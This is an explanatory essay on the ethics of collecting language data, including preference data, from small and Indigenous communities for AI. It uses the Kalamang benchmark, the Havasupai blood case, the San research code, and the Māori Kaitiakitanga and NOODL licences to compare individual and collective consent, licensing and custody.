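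Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with three imaginary communities. Elephant has about ten million first-language speakers, Ocelot half a million and Coyote a handful. A company offers to work with each if the language data is made public or given to the company. Elephant accepts and Ocelot wants time to think. Coyote refuses because a professor once stopped returning recordings of its elders and the government had earlier tried to wipe out its language. Of 163 languages that researchers had called low-resource in the abstracts Liu and colleagues searched, 99 resembled Elephant and only 25 resembled Coyote. Methods and ways of working developed for communities like Elephant may therefore be mistaken for general practice.

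They also surveyed 23 teachers of four endangered North American languages. All but one thought learning apps could be useful, while four saw no use for speech recognition. One teacher described speech recognition as a way for linguists to fund themselves with money that communities needed. The survey was small and informal, but it is enough to show that developers have to ask communities which tools would be useful. When two of the team wanted to build software that splits Cayuga words into their parts, they first asked community members whether it would help. They learned that it would, because teachers were already colour-coding the parts of verbs in class.

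*It's how you do things that matters* (Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson, 2024), a Google Research study, gives the fullest account of good practice. It draws on hour-long interviews with 17 researchers on language technology projects in or with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities in Australia. All 17 insisted that a project must start from a community's need and that researchers must make the mutual benefits clear at the outset. Some mentioned negotiating who would have access to the data. Several wanted results stored in archives because apps and websites soon stop working.

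Most of the interviewees were not Indigenous, none came from a Torres Strait Islander community, and the team found them through its own contacts. Their agreement is good evidence of what experienced researchers believe, but weaker evidence of what communities want. Cooper and colleagues still make one recommendation that would be easy to test, which is that reviewers of papers on Indigenous languages should judge how the researchers worked with the community as well as how accurate the model is.

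### From a village meeting to a benchmark

About 130 people in two villages on an island off western New Guinea speak Kalamang. Since 2024, some of the world's largest AI companies have used the language to show what their models can do.

Visser spent 33 weeks there over four visits between 2015 and 2019. About 50 adults came to her meeting in the village of Mas, where she explained her aims, showed the results of her first visit and said what she would pay. She based the hourly rate on a teacher's salary. When she asked what people would like in return, one person asked for money for the municipality, which she could not provide. She taught English at the school, had a children's book printed and gave every recorded speaker a copy of the recording. One of her three main consultants, Fajaria Yarkuran, wrote 1,849 example sentences for the dictionary.

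Visser keeps the speakers' oral and written consent with the recordings, and reports that no speaker objected to her recording the language, storing it and using it for research. Her account of the meeting mentions a dictionary, children's books and lessons, but not AI. The book version of her grammar, *A grammar of Kalamang* (2022), has a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit, even commercially.

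Garrett Tanzer and colleagues, including Visser, then turned the material into a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book. A model with no prior knowledge of Kalamang receives the grammar, a word list and some translated sentences in its prompt, and must translate new sentences. *Cartridges* (2025) lists 375 sentence pairs among the materials. According to *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026), Tanzer's team reports that Visser obtained community consent for computational use, so the speakers' permission evidently went beyond the original fieldwork.

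"Computational use" can mean many things, and the number of uses soon grew. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, highlighted the Kalamang result when the company launched Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024. *MiniMax-01* (2025) reports that the Chinese company MiniMax tracked the Kalamang score while training its model to handle long texts. Meta's *Llama 4* page lists Kalamang scores alongside results in coding and mathematics.

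In the original test, the model only reads the book, and its parameters stay the same. Other researchers have since trained on the material. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, trained translation models on the book's example sentences, assuming that the community's consent still held. *SIEVE* (2026) uses the grammar to test a way of putting written knowledge into a model's parameters. *A Factorial Study* generates artificial training data from the grammar, and also uses grammars of Mandan, a Native American language, and Tuatschin, a Romansh variety from Switzerland. Its team did not contact either community independently, but chose not to release any translation system without community validation.

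The benchmark works only if models have not seen the answers, so *SIEVE* prints no sample questions. This also keeps some Kalamang out of training data, although *LongBench v2* (2024) prints a Kalamang sentence in full. Withholding questions gives the speakers no say, however, and it does not stop anyone from training on the openly licensed book. Developers will also have no reason to continue the practice once the benchmark is no longer popular.

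Aycock and colleagues also found out which part of the book helps, by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the example sentences and Visser's grammar explanations separately. The sentences made up less than a fifth of the text but accounted for almost all the improvement. Adding the explanations raised the score by only 0.7 points out of 100 for translation into Kalamang and lowered it by 0.3 for translation into English. Visser took her examples from recorded speech where she could, so most of the improvement came from what people in Mas had said. Aycock and colleagues advise anyone who wants translation for such languages to collect more translated sentences, which would increase the demand on speakers.

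Kalamang speakers had little part in judging the results. Aycock and colleagues relied on automatic scores because they could not feasibly engage anyone proficient in the language, and they note that Google's human ratings came from someone who was not fluent. The Dial's *AI Won't Protect Endangered Languages* (2024) reports that the benchmark's creators acknowledged such work might not match the community's goals.

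Visser asked permission more than once, paid people and came back, which is more than can be said for most sources of training data, and there is no record of a complaint from Mas. But someone who agreed to let computers work on Kalamang could hardly have foreseen a product launch at Google. With 130 speakers and a linguist who knew them, it would have been possible to ask again before each new kind of use, but each company would have had to consider itself bound by an agreement it had no part in making.

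### What annotation changes

Field linguists cannot foresee every use of their data either. Robinson admits that documentation is inherently open-ended, because it is meant to serve researchers who have not yet thought of their questions. This is tolerable because the speakers know the linguist, who has usually lived among them, can guess fairly well what they would refuse, and has to face them on the next visit. An Oravi rater who works through a vendor may never learn which company bought her judgements, and the company may know her only by a number.

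Annotation can be fast and paid by the piece while control stays in local hands, as in a project for Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea with about 10,000 speakers. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026), written by a member of the community and two university researchers, describes the platform that the community built to collect translations. Its 77 translators finished the first 2,000 sentences in two weeks and another 1,500 in three days. They earn 0.10 kina per sentence from a fund to which Hula people in the cities contribute. The four reviewers also run the community's language group on WhatsApp, so translators know whom to message with a complaint.

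The Hula group's project grew out of a discussion about translating the Bible. *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* advises outsiders to avoid the Bible, because of its role in colonisation, unless they have a close relationship with the community. The Hula group chose the Bible for itself, and no outside ethics committee could have made that choice for it.

Vavanagi collects translations, which a speaker can read over and correct. Preference data is harder for a speaker to review. If a developer showed an Oravi rater her 500 choices between A and B, she would learn almost nothing about what she had agreed to. She would need to try the trained model, for example by asking it for a letter to her aunt, and then say whether she was still willing to have her judgements used in it. The vendor would have to know where to find her, and the developer would already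 have trained on her judgements by then.

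## Individual and collective consent

If an Oravi rater tries the finished model and dislikes the letters it writes, she can withdraw permission for her own 500 choices, though the other raters may be content. The council may object on behalf of people who never rated anything, because the choices record how everyone in the valley speaks to an aunt, and the model will affect them all. The rater can agree to sell her time, but it is less clear that she alone can consent to a use of the choices that affects the whole valley.

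Geneticists faced this problem before AI developers did. Someone who gives blood also reveals information about her relatives, and journals publish a study of two hundred members of a tribe as a finding about the tribe. Medicine therefore has the best-documented disputes over who must consent, though only some of their lessons apply to language data.

### Four rules

A project that collects language data can follow one of four rules, which give increasing power to people other than the contributor.

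| Rule | Who decides | What a refusal does | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual consent | Each contributor | Removes one person, whom the collector can replace | Nobody speaks for the other people the data describes |
| Consultation, then individual consent | Each contributor, after the community has heard the plan and commented | A community's objection may change the plan but can't stop it | The collector can listen politely and carry on |
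| Joint consent | A community body and each contributor | Either one can prevent the contribution | It needs a body that people accept, and it may cover only the first use |
| Continuing veto | A community body, even after contributors have agreed | Takes back data the collector already holds | Copies and trained models are out of reach, and willing contributors lose their say |

Some health researchers already use joint consent. For *The Gut Bacterial Resistome in the First Two Years of Life*, a study of infants in South Africa, the team signed a memorandum with the Dzimauli Tribal Authority and met community leaders several times to get their approval before asking individuals for signed consent. The free, prior and informed consent in UN texts corresponds to the community's part of joint consent. Individual consent is still necessary, as it is in linguistic fieldwork.

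### Reasons to ask the community

One argument for collective consent is that the knowledge is shared. No Oravi speaker invented the respectful pronoun, so no single speaker can license it. On its own, this reasoning would also require a novelist to get permission from other English speakers, which a novelist does not need. The argument is stronger for knowledge that a community deliberately restricts, such as the religious knowledge some Pueblo communities protect by keeping their languages unwritten.

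Harm to the group is a better reason. In the United States, research on samples or data without personal identifiers generally falls outside the rules that protect human subjects. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* points out that such data can still stigmatise people if it keeps the name of the group. Even if a vendor deletes every Oravi rater's name, the comparisons are in Oravi, so the language identifies the group. Suppose the raters tend to prefer answers that advise waiting a day before going to the clinic. A health official could read this as proof that the Oravi distrust doctors, which would also harm people who never rated an answer.

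Ethics guidelines give researchers little help in explaining such risks. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities*, a systematic review, assessed 38 guidelines and found many general promises to protect a community but no explanation of how to do so. Some guidelines recommended broad consent for "future research".

The remaining argument for collective consent is that it gives people more bargaining power. If a vendor needs 40 raters and a thousand people in the valley could do the work, a rater who asks for better terms loses the job to somebody else. A council that negotiates for all of them can ask for a copy of the data or a say in the instructions. People form trade unions for the same reason, and unions have the same drawback. While the council holds out, someone who needs the wage this month goes without it.

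### The Havasupai and Arizona State University

The Havasupai live in a gorge off the Grand Canyon, and about half of them have diabetes. In 1989 a member of the tribe, Mabel Hanna, asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, for help. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who was also interested in studying schizophrenia. *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents* (Drabiak-Syed, 2010) reports that Martin told Markow the tribe would not want a schizophrenia study, then wrote to the Tribal Council describing a project on diabetes. The council approved the project in May 1990, according to *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* (Kabata, 2024).

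In the first year, more than a hundred donors signed a form that gave the purpose as "to study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", but the man who took the blood told them it was for research on diabetes. A new collector noticed in 1991 that people were wary of signing papers, so from then until 1994 he took only oral consent, again for diabetes research. Kabata writes that nobody sought written consent, which fits these later years but not the first. The team collected blood from over 200 people in all, and Markow shared it with researchers at other universities. Of the 23 papers and dissertations that used the blood, 15 dealt with schizophrenia, inbreeding or ancient migration.

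Markow maintained that the consent form allowed the research on schizophrenia and migration. The wording supports her on schizophrenia, though it is hard to see how migration counts as a disorder. But the donors had agreed to what the collectors told them, and many had never seen a form.

The tribe found out in 2003, when Carletta Tilousi, a Havasupai student at the university, went to a doctoral candidate's presentation and asked whether he had the tribe's permission. He had assumed Markow had arranged it. The tribe banned the university's staff from its reservation, and both the tribe and individual donors sued.

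Besides the misuse of each donor's blood, they objected that the migration research contradicted the tribe's religious account of its origins. In a 1991 grant application, Markow had put the rate of schizophrenia among the Havasupai at 7%, compared with 1% elsewhere, and traced every case to a single medicine man of the 1880s. A pharmacist who oversaw medical services for the tribe knew of no study that could have produced that figure. A claim like this affects every Havasupai, including those who gave no blood.

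The Havasupai case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether a tribe has its own right to consent. A federal judge dismissed the informed consent claim in 2005, reasoning that the donors knew they were having blood drawn, so their consent was valid even if someone had lied about the purpose. A state court later dismissed both suits because the plaintiffs had not given proper notice of their claims, but the appeals court revived them in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008). The university's governing board settled in 2010 by paying $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe, according to Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better*. The tribe had sought $60 million. The board also returned the remaining blood and agreed to a five-year joint programme on health, education and economic development.

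Martin had asked for and received consent from both the Tribal Council and the donors for a study of diabetes, but this joint consent gave neither of them a practical way to stop the next study. The Nuu-chah-nulth of British Columbia had a similar experience. In the 1980s their leaders and every donor signed forms for research on arthritis, and a researcher collected 833 vials of blood. He took it to Utah and then to Oxford, where other scientists used it to study population genetics and viruses that spread through drug injection. The blood came back in 2004, and the Nuu-chah-nulth set up their own ethics committee to control later research.

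Both peoples needed a say over each new use, and the Oravi would too. A rater who accepts a form about "improving AI models" has agreed to something at least as broad as "behavioral/medical disorders", and a vendor may have told her only that she would be helping a chatbot write better letters. A late veto would help the Oravi less, however. The university could return the blood left in its freezers, but a dataset may have been copied any number of times, and withdrawing it does not undo its effect on a model already trained on it.

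### Which groups can consent

Before asking a community for consent, a developer has to work out whether that community is able to give it. *Protecting Communities in Biomedical Research* (Weijer and Emanuel, 2000) proposes a method for doing this. A researcher lists the characteristics that matter, such as whether a community has a legitimate political authority, and uses them to sort communities into types. The researcher then lists the possible protections and the characteristics each one requires. Consent requires someone with the authority to give it on the members' behalf, while consultation requires less. Depending on the community, the result is consent and consultation, consultation alone, or no added protection.

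This fits languages fairly well. A developer would seek the consent of a Sámi parliament but only consult Hausa teachers or health workers. However, protection then depends on a group's institutions rather than its need. If a government has broken up a minority's councils, that earlier wrong leaves the minority with consultation at best. A developer could partly make up for this by treating a strong objection from such a group as a reason to stop, even though nobody in it has the authority to formally refuse.

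*Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research* (Juengst, 1998) rejected group permission altogether, describing it in the subtitle as "Conceptually Confusing, Morally Hazardous, and Practically Useless". The paper appeared during a dispute over the Human Genome Diversity Project, a plan to study the DNA of 400 to 500 isolated peoples. According to Kabata, Indigenous groups issued at least 30 declarations against the project. Juengst argued that population geneticists study demes, or breeding populations, and that researchers cannot ask a deme for permission because nobody can identify it before the research begins. A tribe has different boundaries from a deme, so its permission is at most a substitute.

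The objection has little force for recordings, because people usually know what language they are speaking. It has more force for preference data, because a developer can't know which group shares a view until it has collected the judgements. The people who agree on how to answer a grieving widow may be the older Oravi, or churchgoers who speak three different languages. But a tribe may have good reason to object even if it is not, strictly speaking, the group under study. The Arizona papers reported findings about the Havasupai, and the tribe bore the stigma regardless of the boundaries of its deme.

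### The San Council and its critics

According to Down To Earth's *The San people of southern Africa*, the San are former hunter-gatherers who number about 130,000 across five countries. In 2010 geneticists published the full genome of one San man from Namibia and partial sequences from three others. All four were over 80 and could not read, so they gave oral consent on video. Three universities and the Namibian health ministry had approved the work. A regional San organisation protested that the researchers had not asked for its approval and that terms such as "Bushmen" were demeaning. The researchers replied that the participants had chosen the term.

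The affair exposed a difficulty with both individual and collective consent. Kabata cites research by Botes, who doubted that the four men had understood what they agreed to, because the researchers conducted the consent process in English. Botes wanted the San Council's consent as an added protection, but also found that San people in South Africa made such decisions for themselves, without consulting the Council.

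San leaders responded to the dispute by launching the South African San Institute's *San Code of Research Ethics* (2017), the first such code from an Indigenous group in Africa. It requires respect, honesty, justice and fairness, and care, and puts the San Council in charge of a process that runs from the first idea for a study to its publication. The San leader Andries Steenkamp had asked researchers to "come through the door, not the window". The Council has no legal power to punish researchers who bypass the process, but San communities can refuse to work with their institutions again, and in extreme cases the Council might publish the researchers' names in a "black book".

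*The limitations of research codes and contracts* (Koot, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes a researcher who wanted to work with the ǂKhomani San in 2019 but could not reach the Council until she travelled to the region. Its representatives told her that they would have to approve everyone she interviewed, and that she could not meet "uneducated" members of the community because they would give her the wrong information. Several ǂKhomani told her that they were willing to talk, but only if she had a letter from the Council, because they feared punishment without one. She gave up after four weeks. On another occasion, a family turned down a researcher because he or she had a contract signed by the Council, and the family felt that the Council did not represent them. They took part after drawing up their own contract.

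Most of this paper's authors are outside ethnographers, who have an interest in easier access, but several are San, and they all support the code's aims. Their evidence comes from a handful of encounters, so it can't show how the Council usually behaves, but it does show how collective consent can go wrong. A body with the power to refuse a project also used that power to choose who could speak, and the people it excluded had the least influence over it.

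A language council could do the same to women, if only men sit on it, or to young people who mix their language with a bigger one. Emigrants may have no seat. Even honest and popular leaders may disagree with each other, as Lakota tribes did over one language organisation. These are reasons to limit what a council approves, though not necessarily to abandon joint consent. A council could decide whether a project goes ahead, on which topics and under what terms, and leave the choice of raters to a procedure open to any speaker. It could also be required to answer within a fixed time, so that it can't block a project by not replying.

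Collective consent is harder to obtain when a community spans several countries. The San Council cannot approve work outside South Africa, as TRUST's *The San Code of Research Ethics* notes, so its permission would not have covered the four elders in Namibia. For Arabic dialects, *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (Zaghouani, 2026) recommends advisory boards with speakers from several countries, from towns and villages, and of different ages. Zaghouani acknowledges that representatives of a scattered population may be hard to find, and nobody has yet tested these guidelines on a project. A board chosen by the project's organisers can give useful advice, but its agreement is not the community's consent.

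### Meetings, signatures and an open website

Language projects mostly rely on individual consent, sometimes after consultation. SAFARI used individual consent forms, while Visser's work on Kalamang combined individual consent with a village meeting.

The largest recent project to combine meetings with individual consent is in Bangladesh, where a government agency, the Bangladesh Computer Council, has published data from 42 minority language varieties online. *Oral to Web* (Rashid, 2026) describes how the team held awareness meetings in eight regions, explained the project to community leaders and asked for comments. All the speakers and validators gave informed consent. Over 90 days, fieldworkers asked 77 speakers to translate words and sentences from Bengali and to act out conversations, such as one at a police station. They collected 85,792 text entries and about 107 hours of audio. Before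 publication, the team showed each finished dataset to community members "for review and acceptance" and corrected the mistakes those members found.

This last step comes close to community approval, but Rashid reports no refusal and no procedure for handling one. Rashid, who planned the project and made its main scientific decisions, acknowledges that long-term governance, community control and the right to withdraw data still need attention "in future phases". The website has no access restrictions, so anyone may have copied the recordings by then. On data sovereignty, Rashid says that the government hosts the data for the benefit of the communities and the public, but this gives the communities no power over it.

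The risk is clearest for Rengmitcha, the smallest language, which has about six remaining speakers, all over 60. The corpus contains 125 minutes of their speech. Each entry names the speaker, though with so few speakers, their neighbours would recognise them anyway. Rashid may well be right that these are the last systematic recordings anyone will make. That is a strong reason to make them but a weaker reason to release them without restriction, especially when the project plans to use the corpus to train speech recognition and synthetic voices.

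It also matters who collects the data. Two fifths of the entries come from the Chittagong Hill Tracts, where the state fought an Indigenous insurgency until 1997, and neighbouring Cox's Bazar. Rashid thanks communities for welcoming the teams into their homes, and many speakers were probably glad of the attention to their languages. But refusing a government project at a public meeting takes some confidence, and the fieldwork schedule allowed about three days per language, which left little time to reconsider.

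### A language with three dialects and two councils

Tolvari, another invented language, has three dialects. Hill speakers live in one country, and River and Coast speakers live in the country next door. A developer wants Tolvari preference data for a general chatbot. The Hill council supports this because it wants the chatbot for its clinics. The River council opposes it because the police in its country watch minority activists and could use the model to read their messages in Tolvari. Coast speakers have no council. Mina, whose parents are River people, lives in Rotterdam and would like to sell the developer 2,000 judgements at 50 cents each.

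If the developer needs only individual consent, Mina earns her $1,000, and anyone else in the three regions who hears about the work can do the same. The developer may never learn that the River council exists, let alone why it objects.

Consultation would at least bring the police to the developer's attention. The developer might then leave out political topics or decide not to offer the product in the second country. On the Coast, it would have to choose whom to consult, and its choice would affect what it heard. But if the developer held all the meetings and then went ahead without changing its plans, it would not have broken the rule, and Mina could still sell her judgements.

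Under joint consent, the Hill project can start and the River project cannot. Coast speakers have not refused, but a strict reading would permanently exclude them because they have no body that can give collective consent. The sensible fallback is to consult them widely and then rely on individual consent, without letting either neighbouring council decide for them.

Mina's case is harder. If the River council can stop her, it controls the work of someone in another country who has never voted for it. If it can't, the developer can hire two hundred River emigrants in Rotterdam and the council's refusal has no effect. A workable compromise would let Mina sell her judgements as one Tolvari speaker among others, but bar the developer from recruiting emigrants as a substitute for the River region or describing the result as River data. This gives the council less than it wants, but stops the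 developer from using Mina to get round the refusal.

With a continuing veto, a newly elected Hill council could withdraw the Hill judgements two years later, including those of raters who were proud of the work. The River council might then ask for a veto over the Hill data too, since a model that understands one dialect will understand much of the other. That veto would let one council govern all three groups, but without it the activists would be exposed to police surveillance. Dividing the data between councils can't solve this, because the danger comes from how the police use the model. An enforceable ban on surveillance would protect the River council more than a vote on who may rate letters.

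### When the data is an opinion

A community can keep a recording private by withholding it, but if it withholds preference judgements, the decision is left to whoever does take part. Suppose that Hill raters prefer a chatbot that addresses patients by their first names 80% of the time, and River raters only 20% of the time. If both groups supply equal numbers of comparisons, the two styles score equally. If the River group stays out, first names are preferred in 80% of comparisons, and the chatbot learns to use them with River patients as well. The River council's refusal would mean that its people lose their influence over the model but may still encounter it. A developer that respects the refusal should therefore not present the chatbot as suitable for River speakers.

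A council's veto over raters' judgements can also come close to censorship. In a hypothetical prompt, a wife writes that her husband hits her. One answer refers her to the village elders and the other gives her the number of a shelter. If most of the women who rate the pair choose the shelter, and the council then removes those comparisons, the dataset will record the council's values as though they were the women's. A council that objects to the subject can say so before rating begins, but it should not be able to remove judgements after seeing the results.

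Individual consent has the opposite fault, because a developer can present the honest opinions of forty students as the values of the Oravi. Neither Meta's nor NVIDIA's preference dataset shows how to deal with this. A developer could at least publish the raters' ages, regions and sex in broad groups, and let the council add a statement of where it disagrees.

The medical precedents are least useful on this point. A council that handpicks raters, as the San Council wanted to do with interviewees, can largely decide the results, while one that handpicks blood donors may skew the sample but can't change what is in anyone's blood.

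## Licences, custody and access controls

The Oravi council might give a developer 5,000 judgements about letters on condition that the developer uses them only to improve its model's Oravi and never gives them to the police. The developer's staff may intend to comply, but the file will probably still be there after they leave, and the people who use it next may not know what was agreed.

The council has three options, each of which gives it more control than the one before but also costs more. It can attach a label to the data stating its wishes. It can use a licence or contract, which binds whoever accepts it. Or it can keep the files on machines it controls, so that outsiders have to bring their models to the data.

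### What an open licence permits

Researchers often share language data under an open licence such as the Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY), which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute a work, even commercially, as long as they credit the source. The licensor cannot choose who uses the work or withdraw permission from someone who keeps to the terms. Other Creative Commons licences rule out commercial use, or require people who publish a changed version to share it on the same terms (share-alike). With CC0, creators waive their rights altogether. None of these licences requires users to ask first, so companies could test their models on the Kalamang grammar without contacting anyone in Mas.

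Much of the objection to open licences is economic. Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing*, compares a researcher in Nairobi with a multinational that downloads the same dataset. The terms are identical, but the multinational has the computers and staff to bring out a product first, and may take the market before any local firm has something to sell. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* adds a cultural objection, which is that a uniform licence disregards local customs about sharing and ownership. (CIPIT is a technology-law centre at Strathmore University in Kenya.)

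An open licence is not always the community's choice. Tarkowski cites Chijioke Okorie, a legal scholar who found at a workshop that many people in African language technology used open licences without fully understanding them. Okorie also says that funders typically require the people they pay to release data under CC0.

The conditions of open licences rest on copyright, so they hardly apply to a preference label, such as a choice between two letters. To control the use of such labels, a community needs a contract that people accept before they get the file.

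### Te Hiku Media's Kaitiakitanga licence

The licence takes its name from the Māori principle of guardianship. In *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), Te Hiku Media explains that it is the guardian, not the owner, of the recordings people have entrusted to it, and that it looks after them under *tikanga*, Māori customs and protocols. Its licence requires any benefit to return to the source of the data. A guardian answers to the speakers and their descendants, so it is not free to sell the archive as an owner would be. The distinction would probably matter less in court, where Te Hiku Media would have to rely on copyright or a contract.

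The licence also gives a reason for not opening everything. Most Māori and other Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from public tools and data, so by releasing their own they would "further allow [themselves] to be colonised digitally".

Te Hiku Media decides each request for access under tikanga (Māori customs and values). Its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers an interface through which other programs can send in speech for processing, and offers access only to people whose intentions fit tikanga. In *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2023), the broadcaster warned that its small team could not respond to every request and would give priority to Indigenous communities and their supporters.

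*How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) lists the prohibited uses of the Papa Reo interface: surveillance, tracking, building Māori corpora, mining Māori data, and anything else inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty. Everyone who wants access must sign a legally binding agreement to follow these restrictions.

Without the ban on building corpora, a company could run thousands of hours of Māori radio through the recogniser and train its own system on the transcripts, gaining much of the value of Te Hiku Media's work without touching the original recordings. The licence also bans surveillance, as the River council wanted for Tolvari, but the ban binds only those who sign. The last prohibition is vague, which lets Te Hiku Media object to uses nobody has thought of yet but might make it hard for a judge to apply.

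Licence terms differ between products, mainly over who becomes the guardian of the data a user submits. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* covers Kaituhi, a transcription service. Whoever uploads a recording remains its guardian, may share it within their own organisation, and decides whether Te Hiku Media can use it to improve the service. Any attempt to use Kaituhi to build Māori datasets or language models breaches the licence.

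Rongo, a pronunciation app, processes speech on the user's phone, and Te Hiku Media receives no data unless the user chooses to share it. If a user shares a recording, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of that recording and of the scores the model gave it. Te Hiku Media may then use both to improve its models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation.

Those scores are relevant to alignment data, where a judgement can be more valuable than the text it refers to. An Oravi licence that covered only "letters" would leave out the raters' choices between them. The licence should name those choices, the raters' explanations, and the scores from any reward model trained on the choices.

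Te Hiku Media calls the licence a work in progress, which will "evolve as we see fit". That suits a guardian who expects new threats, but a company building a product needs to know what it will be allowed to do in three years. A signed agreement would normally fix the terms, unless it allowed one side to change them.

Other groups need Te Hiku Media's approval to adopt the licence. In *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences*, Taiuru (2021) published variants for tribes, subtribes, *marae* (communal meeting places), organisations and families, reasoning that no single body represents all Māori. These let people use and distribute the data freely, provided they keep the licence attached and do not sell the data or use it commercially. A university could therefore repost a tribe's data for anyone to download, which would not be possible under Te Hiku Media's practice of considering each request.

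### From a radio archive to a speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media wrote these terms while building technology that people wanted to use. In 2013, elders agreed that it should put its archive online for members of the five iwi, 84% of whom live outside the Far North. According to NVIDIA, the platform now holds about 1,000 hours of recordings of native speakers, some born in the late nineteenth century. Transcribing the recordings by hand was too slow, so Te Hiku Media set out to automate the work with public money and help from a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, according to National Indigenous Times.

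Te Hiku Media staff first explained the project to elders and asked them to come to the station and read phrases aloud. This produced the kind of voices found in the archive, but not nearly enough speech, so in 2018 Te Hiku Media launched a competition, described in The Spinoff, through the app *Kōrero Māori*. More than 2,500 people signed up within ten days and read over 200,000 phrases, or more than 300 hours of speech. The app's description places all the recordings under the Kaitiakitanga licence.

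The broadcaster Te Hiku Media trained its models on eight NVIDIA A100 processors in its own building, using NVIDIA's open-source software. NVIDIA, which sells the processors, reports that the recogniser transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy and speech that mixes Māori and English with 82%, but does not describe the test. Te Hiku Media accepts open software but objects to giving away the recordings and the models it made from them.

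Te Hiku Media attributes its success in gathering data partly to trust, and the turnout supports that. The favour was small, at seven minutes each, and thousands of people did it for a broadcaster that had been on the air since 1990. A similar campaign for preference data might go more slowly, because reading a phrase aloud takes a few seconds, while comparing two answers about a sick child takes thought and a good command of the language.

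Custody also depends on everyday security practices. Mahelona lists storage options ranging from a New Zealand cloud company to Amazon, and names collaborators' passwords as a weak point. A community that owns the building, the machines and the files can still lose control of its data if a university partner reuses a password.

A newer Māori project has taken a similar approach with a synthetic voice. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, chose not to release the voice model publicly. Keegan is discussing its guardianship with the Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa iwi because it "needs to sit with them", not with the university. A Wellington company, Catalyst IT, donated hosting and computing power for a year, after which the iwi may have to find someone else to pay for both.

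### Licences with different terms for different users

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) tries to keep the convenience of an open licence while setting different terms for users in rich and poor countries. Okorie designed it with Melissa Omino, another legal scholar, after consulting African language communities. People in countries that the World Bank does not class as high-income can use the data on credit and share-alike terms like those in Creative Commons. People in high-income countries must also first provide a benefit that the dataset's provider has specified, such as money, computing power, training or a part in developing the system. The licence does not prohibit commercial use.

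CIPIT also lists a condition that users in developing countries must keep the data within developing nations. A start-up in Kisumu that stores its files with an American cloud company might unknowingly break this rule.

The country test produces some odd results. Tarkowski points out that it exempts companies in China, which include some of the largest AI developers. A Māori or Sámi school, however, would count as a rich user because New Zealand and Norway are high-income countries. Lelapa AI, a South African research lab, argued during the consultation for distinguishing between Africa and the rest of the world, as it did in its own licence, part of the Esethu Framework. That licence's terms for users outside Africa apply to Chinese companies, but also to a university in Bangladesh. The framework's first dataset contains speech read aloud by native speakers of isiXhosa, one of South Africa's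 official languages.

So far NOODL covers one dataset, DhoNam, which contains speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers. Lilian Wanzare of Maseno University led the work, and the dataset's contributors chose the licence in workshops. Their choice is better evidence of consent than a funder's requirement, though it does not amount to a mandate from all Dholuo speakers.

DhoNam is available through the Mozilla Data Collective, where, according to Olewale and colleagues, contributors act as stewards who govern how others license and use their datasets. The protection therefore depends on which licence a provider picks. Tarkowski, in a report the Mozilla Foundation commissioned, says the extra steps between a user and the data are deliberate, because they make the user deal with the people behind it.

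### Labels for data that somebody else holds

Communities often have no chance to license a recording, because an archive or a library already holds it. For this situation, the non-profit Local Contexts offers Traditional Knowledge (TK) labels, which are digital tags showing where an item comes from and how the community wants people to treat it. Kukutai gives the example of the Passamaquoddy, a people of north-eastern North America, who have labelled 1890 wax-cylinder recordings held by the Library of Congress.

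A related set, the Biocultural labels, covers research data. One label shows that a community has set conditions for consent, others show that it is open to collaboration or commercial use, and another shows that several communities have rights in the same material. Three Māori tribes have applied such labels to a national biodiversity database. The label for several communities would suit Tolvari, whose Hill and River councils both have a claim.

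Labels are not legally enforceable. They help institutions and researchers who, as Kukutai describes them, want to do the right thing, and they make it harder for anyone to plead ignorance. But a program that copies files in bulk will usually ignore them, and a label can get lost when somebody merges the file into a larger collection.

| Tool | Who may use the data | On what terms | Who could sue |
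|---|---|---|---|
| CC BY | Anyone | Credit | The copyright holder |
| Kaitiakitanga licence (Papa Reo) | People whom Te Hiku Media approves | Signed agreement with forbidden uses | Te Hiku Media |
| NOODL | Anyone who meets the terms for their country | Credit and share-alike; users in high-income countries provide a benefit first | The dataset's provider |
| Esethu licence | Anyone who meets the terms for their region | Different terms inside and outside Africa | The dataset's provider |
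| Mozilla Data Collective | Depends on the dataset | Those the provider chooses | The dataset's provider |
| TK labels | Anyone who can reach the item | The community's stated wishes | Nobody, on the strength of the label alone |

Courts have enforced Creative Commons licences, but nobody appears to have sued under any of the other tools. That could mean that users comply, that breaches go unnoticed, or that nobody can afford a lawyer. Tarkowski leaves open whether communities could enforce benefit sharing, since someone would have to monitor how the data is used. The right to sue usually belongs to the provider, often a university or a company. If the provider decides not to sue because it wants to stay on good terms with a large developer, the speakers may be unable to sue in its place.

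### The three levels applied to Oravi preference data

The council could label the 5,000 Oravi comparisons "Ask the council before commercial use" at almost no cost. But developers combine many datasets for training, and people using the combined data won't see a notice on the original download page. The council should therefore put the condition in every row, in a standard form that software can filter on, so that developers who want to comply can do so automatically.

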